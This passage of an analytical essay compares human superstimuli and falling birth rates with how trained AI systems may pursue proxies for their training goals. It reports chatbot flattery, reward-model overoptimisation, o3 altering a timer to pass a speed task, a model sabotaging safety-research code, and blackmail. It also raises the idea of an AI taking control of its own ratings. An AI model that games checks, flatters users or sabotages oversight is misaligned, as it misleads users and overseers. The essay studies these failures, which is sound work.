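In the American surveys in Myers and Hooper, the share of girls aged 15 to 19 who had recently had sex without contraception fell from 4.6 per cent in 2002 to 1.6 per cent in the late 2010s, while the share having sex hardly changed. Among women aged 25 to 29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 to 61 per cent. So contraception can explain most of the change among teenagers, whose births fell most, but something else is reducing sex among women in their late twenties. Phones or later marriage might equally be the cause.

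Contraceptive devices alone do not explain the long decline in births either. Vogl notes that in the West the decline largely preceded effective modern methods. In a randomised trial in rural Burkina Faso, where women had about five children each, free contraception alone had no effect on births. Across poorer countries since the Second World War, births have fallen roughly in step with the number of children women say they want. The American record is more mixed. The economists Bailey and Hershbein attribute a second, later fall to supply-side factors, including better contraception, though the pill helps only people who want to avoid a pregnancy.

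Most of the evidence that people do not pursue fitness therefore comes from people choosing to have small families. At their highest estimated effects, the four superstimuli in the table would together account for 0.26 of the 5.4-child difference between the average white American woman of 1800 and the average American woman today, or about 5 per cent. Superstimuli show that an appetite can keep operating after it stops being useful, but they show much less about why people have two children instead of seven.

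A 2012 study by Anna Goodman and colleagues suggests that small families bring success in school and work at the expense of fitness. The study covered about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants up to 2009. Children from small families had better school results and higher incomes, and so did their own children, but people who had more children also had more descendants several generations later. These results count against one possible defense of the local-exploitation reading, which is that small families are a sensible way to pursue fitness because parents can invest more in each child.

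### What selection would do

If susceptibility to a product runs in families and reduces the number of children people have, it should become rarer. How fast depends heavily on how strongly it is inherited. The invented product leaves a tenth of people with 30 per cent fewer children. If every child were exactly as susceptible as its parents, the susceptible share would fall from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent in one generation and to 1.8 per cent in five.

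Real traits are rarely inherited so faithfully. Suppose instead that susceptibility varies by degrees, that the most susceptible tenth of people lose 30 per cent of their children, and that genes account for 30 per cent of the variation between people. Under the standard equation that animal breeders use, the share of people this susceptible would fall from 10 per cent to about 8.7 per cent after five generations, or roughly 140 years. Products usually change sooner than that, and genes that protect against one may do nothing against the next.

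Selection could also act on how many children people want. Cannell expects that if other drives fail too often, the genes of people who consciously aim for descendants will spread. One commenter expects groups with large families, such as the Amish, to eventually outnumber everyone else. Another replied that the differences between such groups are mostly cultural, and that outside influence has so far weakened them all to some degree. A group that has six children per couple but loses five of them to the surrounding society does not grow. dynomight thinks much of people's remaining interest in having children comes from culture, and guesses that he would want them less if he had grown up where people thought babies were gauche.

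Even strong selection need not produce people who care about fitness. It would favour anything that led to more surviving children, including a greater fondness for babies, a dislike of phones or carelessness with contraception. Birth rates could recover completely while people still pursued proxies, and a later product could exploit any new proxies.

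## What the cases imply about trained AI systems

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and use a procedure called gradient descent to nudge each parameter in the direction that improves the network's score on some task. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It*, because developers choose what to reward but don't design the resulting mind.

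They then argue from the human cases that nobody can use an AI system's training to predict what it will pursue once it is much more capable. Training keeps whatever inner machinery earns a good score, and many different sets of goals could earn the same score. The differences between these goals appear only when the system has options it lacked in training. An observer who knew only that selection had favoured eating energy-rich food would not have predicted ice cream, let alone a calorie-free sweetener. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they call the link between training and goals "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

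The animal cases suggest that it is too strong to claim that no one could ever predict what a trained system will pursue. Someone who knew that gulls had never met an oversized egg could have guessed that they might accept one. Ice cream's general appeal was also predictable, because it combines sugar and fat, even if people's preference for eating it cold wasn't. But these predictions require knowledge of how the animal's responses work, as well as of what selection favoured. Researchers know much less about how a large neural network produces its behaviour, so the claim is better supported if it is limited to what they can predict now.

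### Chatbots that learned to flatter

Yudkowsky and Soares's best current example is flattery. Developers often train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers, and those judgements fit the goal of winning the user's approval just as well as the goal of helping the user. They think that chatbots have ended up with something like an impulse to flatter, which does the most harm to users who are losing touch with reality. They point out in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* (If Anyone Builds It) that ChatGPT will advise against egging on a psychotic person and then do it.

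OpenAI's account of one failure supports part of this explanation. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began to withdraw it within days. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update's changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI thought that together they might have caused the flattery.

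Ratings are not the only reason models flatter users. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were about as likely to echo a user's opinions as models trained on human preferences. Models probably learn some of their flattery by imitating how people write to each other.

The example is also in tension with the inference it illustrates. Yudkowsky and Soares write that theory had predicted this failure for decades. If so, people can sometimes predict, at least in outline, how a trained system will depart from its makers' aims.

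Flattery is also something like a superstimulus for the user. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. If developers train the next model on ratings like these, they will reward more flattery.

### Optimising against a learned scorer

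Researchers can measure this kind of failure directly. Asking a person to judge every answer a chatbot gives is slow, so developers collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the scorer, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The score is a proxy for quality, and the harder developers optimize for it, the more they select answers that the scorer overrates.

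This can make answers worse. In an invented example, ordinary answers have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. One answer in a thousand contains a trick that raises its score to 10, although its quality is −2.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
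|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

As the search grows, the score keeps rising, but quality peaks and then collapses, because a larger search is more likely to find an output that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Ordinary errors alone would make the score overstate quality, but quality would still rise. The collapse comes from outputs of a kind the scorer never learned to judge, much as selection never corrected a gull's response to eggs larger than any in its nest.

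In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed the same pattern in language models. They used one large scorer as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. When they then selected answers by the small scorers' ratings, the large scorer's rating rose at first and then fell. For selecting the best of many answers, the large scorer's rating followed

quality = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

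where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, *α* is the initial gain and *β* is how quickly the gain is lost. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Larger scorers and more training data postponed the fall.

More recent systems also exploit scorers written in ordinary computer code. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code, but in under 1 per cent of runs on a larger set of other tasks. When the task was to make a program faster, it sometimes altered the timer. METR asked the model ten times whether such a solution matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. By the test applied earlier to people, the model did not cheat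 because it misunderstood what the user wanted.

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the link between training and behaviour is complicated. But the researchers also found the problem and a partial remedy, which evolution cannot do deliberately.

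### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this difference his main objection. Evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers are trying to produce systems that behave well in them. Developers can test a system in many environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape its mind directly, look inside it to a limited extent, and train it away from any general desire to replicate or gain power.

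Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that natural selection could act only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, so they think it resembles learning more than evolution. Learning can shape values predictably. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

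Medieval merchants who had grown up with the Church's ban on interest devised contracts that gave lenders much the same return under another name. Training had shaped what they condemned, but the lesson was too narrow to cover the new contracts, which makes their example less reassuring than it might seem.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome is a bottleneck but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that the bottleneck made selection favour simple solutions, and that genes for real friendship were a simple way to make someone look like a good friend. Gradient descent favours simplicity less strongly, so it might produce an AI that looks like a good friend without being one. Neither side has shown how large this effect is.

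Barnett and colleagues also object that the book offers almost no evidence from real systems. They regard the bad behaviour described in its online supplement, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, as human rather than alien. That is often true, but a powerful system with a blackmailer's motives would still be dangerous. Their stronger objection is to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers will have only one try, because a system able to kill everyone leaves no chance to correct a mistake. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can learn from the failures.

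The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want. He expects that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour seen today, and that the method would fail only far beyond current human abilities. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that selection controls only what it tests. For example, tigers are bright orange because their prey see the colour poorly, and breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

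Farming provides an example that supports both of them. Breeders who pick the hens that lay the most eggs can end up with birds that succeed by pecking their cage-mates. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported that selecting whole cages instead cut the hens' annual death rate from 68 to 9 per cent within a few generations. The better measure largely removed the old one's unwanted side effect. But Muir could count dead hens, whereas a capable AI system might conceal its failures.

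### How much the argument rests on evolution

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, thinks MacAskill misread the book. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution and examples from AI only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated and poorly understood. Their claim that alignment is unrealistically difficult, he argues, also depends on some problems being hard to spot or fix, and on some appearing only after a system has deliberated at length, corrected itself or built other systems. One commenter replied that the book does not clearly separate a single training run from the whole process of developing an AI system, and that few readers would interpret it as Gillen does.

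Gillen's version is the better argument, but the cases in food, sex and games support only its first step, that a drive can persist after it stops being useful. They provide no evidence on whether engineers can spot and fix the problem in a machine.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger restates the argument without appealing to evolution. He argues that training tends to produce minds with many inner forces that happen to balance at a good score. He says today's systems show signs of such forces, and developers' fixes seem to hide the problems without reaching their causes. For example, some safeguards failed when users switched to Portuguese. MacAskill, who has put the risk at 1 to 10 per cent, answered that he takes the danger seriously but sees no case for being confident that all such work will be insufficient.

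Hanson objects more broadly that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or culture. If nobody can predict what changed minds will want, he argues, people should also fear their own great-grandchildren. He thinks training probably gives some evidence about later behaviour. He also doubts that all influence must come early, since people might go on rewarding and correcting AI systems for a long time.

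One commenter replied that good things last because people who value them deliberately make more people who do, whereas random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine. But much cultural change is unplanned, including the long fall in American family size, and Americans today still love their children. Human values can evidently change a great deal and remain recognisable, though the people who inherited them also inherited human brains, which an AI system does not have.

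### If the human cases are only local

If the local-exploitation reading is right, superstimuli give little reason to expect a trained system to pursue one proxy to a disastrous extreme. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science, points out that nobody starves from eating too much sucralose, and that in a society with too much sugar the sweetener may improve reproductive fitness. The reviewer also argues that people rarely maximise anything because their many drives pull against one another. He would like to kill the mosquitoes in his garden, for example, but doesn't spray because the pesticide would also kill butterflies and fireflies.

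Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a single goal that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make a system seek more matter and energy. The reviewer answers that conflict between goals holds people back more than satisfaction does. But the garden shows the limits of that protection, since the mosquitoes survive only because the reviewer cares about the butterflies. A system with many goals would spare people only if some of those goals gave people enough weight.

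The local-exploitation reading is also consistent with the claim that a mind need not adopt the aim that shaped it. Humans are an example on both readings, though Sotala disputes that fitness was ever the aim. An AI system could therefore behave as its developers wish in nearly all circumstances without sharing their purpose, just as most people have children without trying to spread their genes.

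The difference would matter more for a system that could rearrange its surroundings. Human drives check one another partly because the things people want still tend to come together. Someone who wants to raise a child must usually produce one, and someone who wants company must put up with real people. An agent that could make whatever it liked could satisfy each proxy separately, as with Yudkowsky's artificial children. A system that sought approval could take control of the ratings instead of earning good ones. Developers cannot safely test for this, because a weak system never has that choice and a convincing simulation of real power would be hard to build.

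Cannell's reassurance that a species can absorb the failures of many individuals also applies poorly to AI systems. Copies of an AI model share the same parameters, so they usually have the same flaws, whereas people differ. The April 2025 update, for example, changed ChatGPT for a very large number of people at once.

How much this matters depends on what developers build. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a superintelligence with nearly every human value except a liking for novelty might still produce a bad future. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that small flaws are dangerous in a system that pursues long-term aims as hard as it can. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely, in which much larger errors would be tolerable. He also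 notes that models learn early from human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of honesty and harm. But o3 altered a timer even though it could tell that the user did not want this, so having the right concept does not ensure that a system acts on it.
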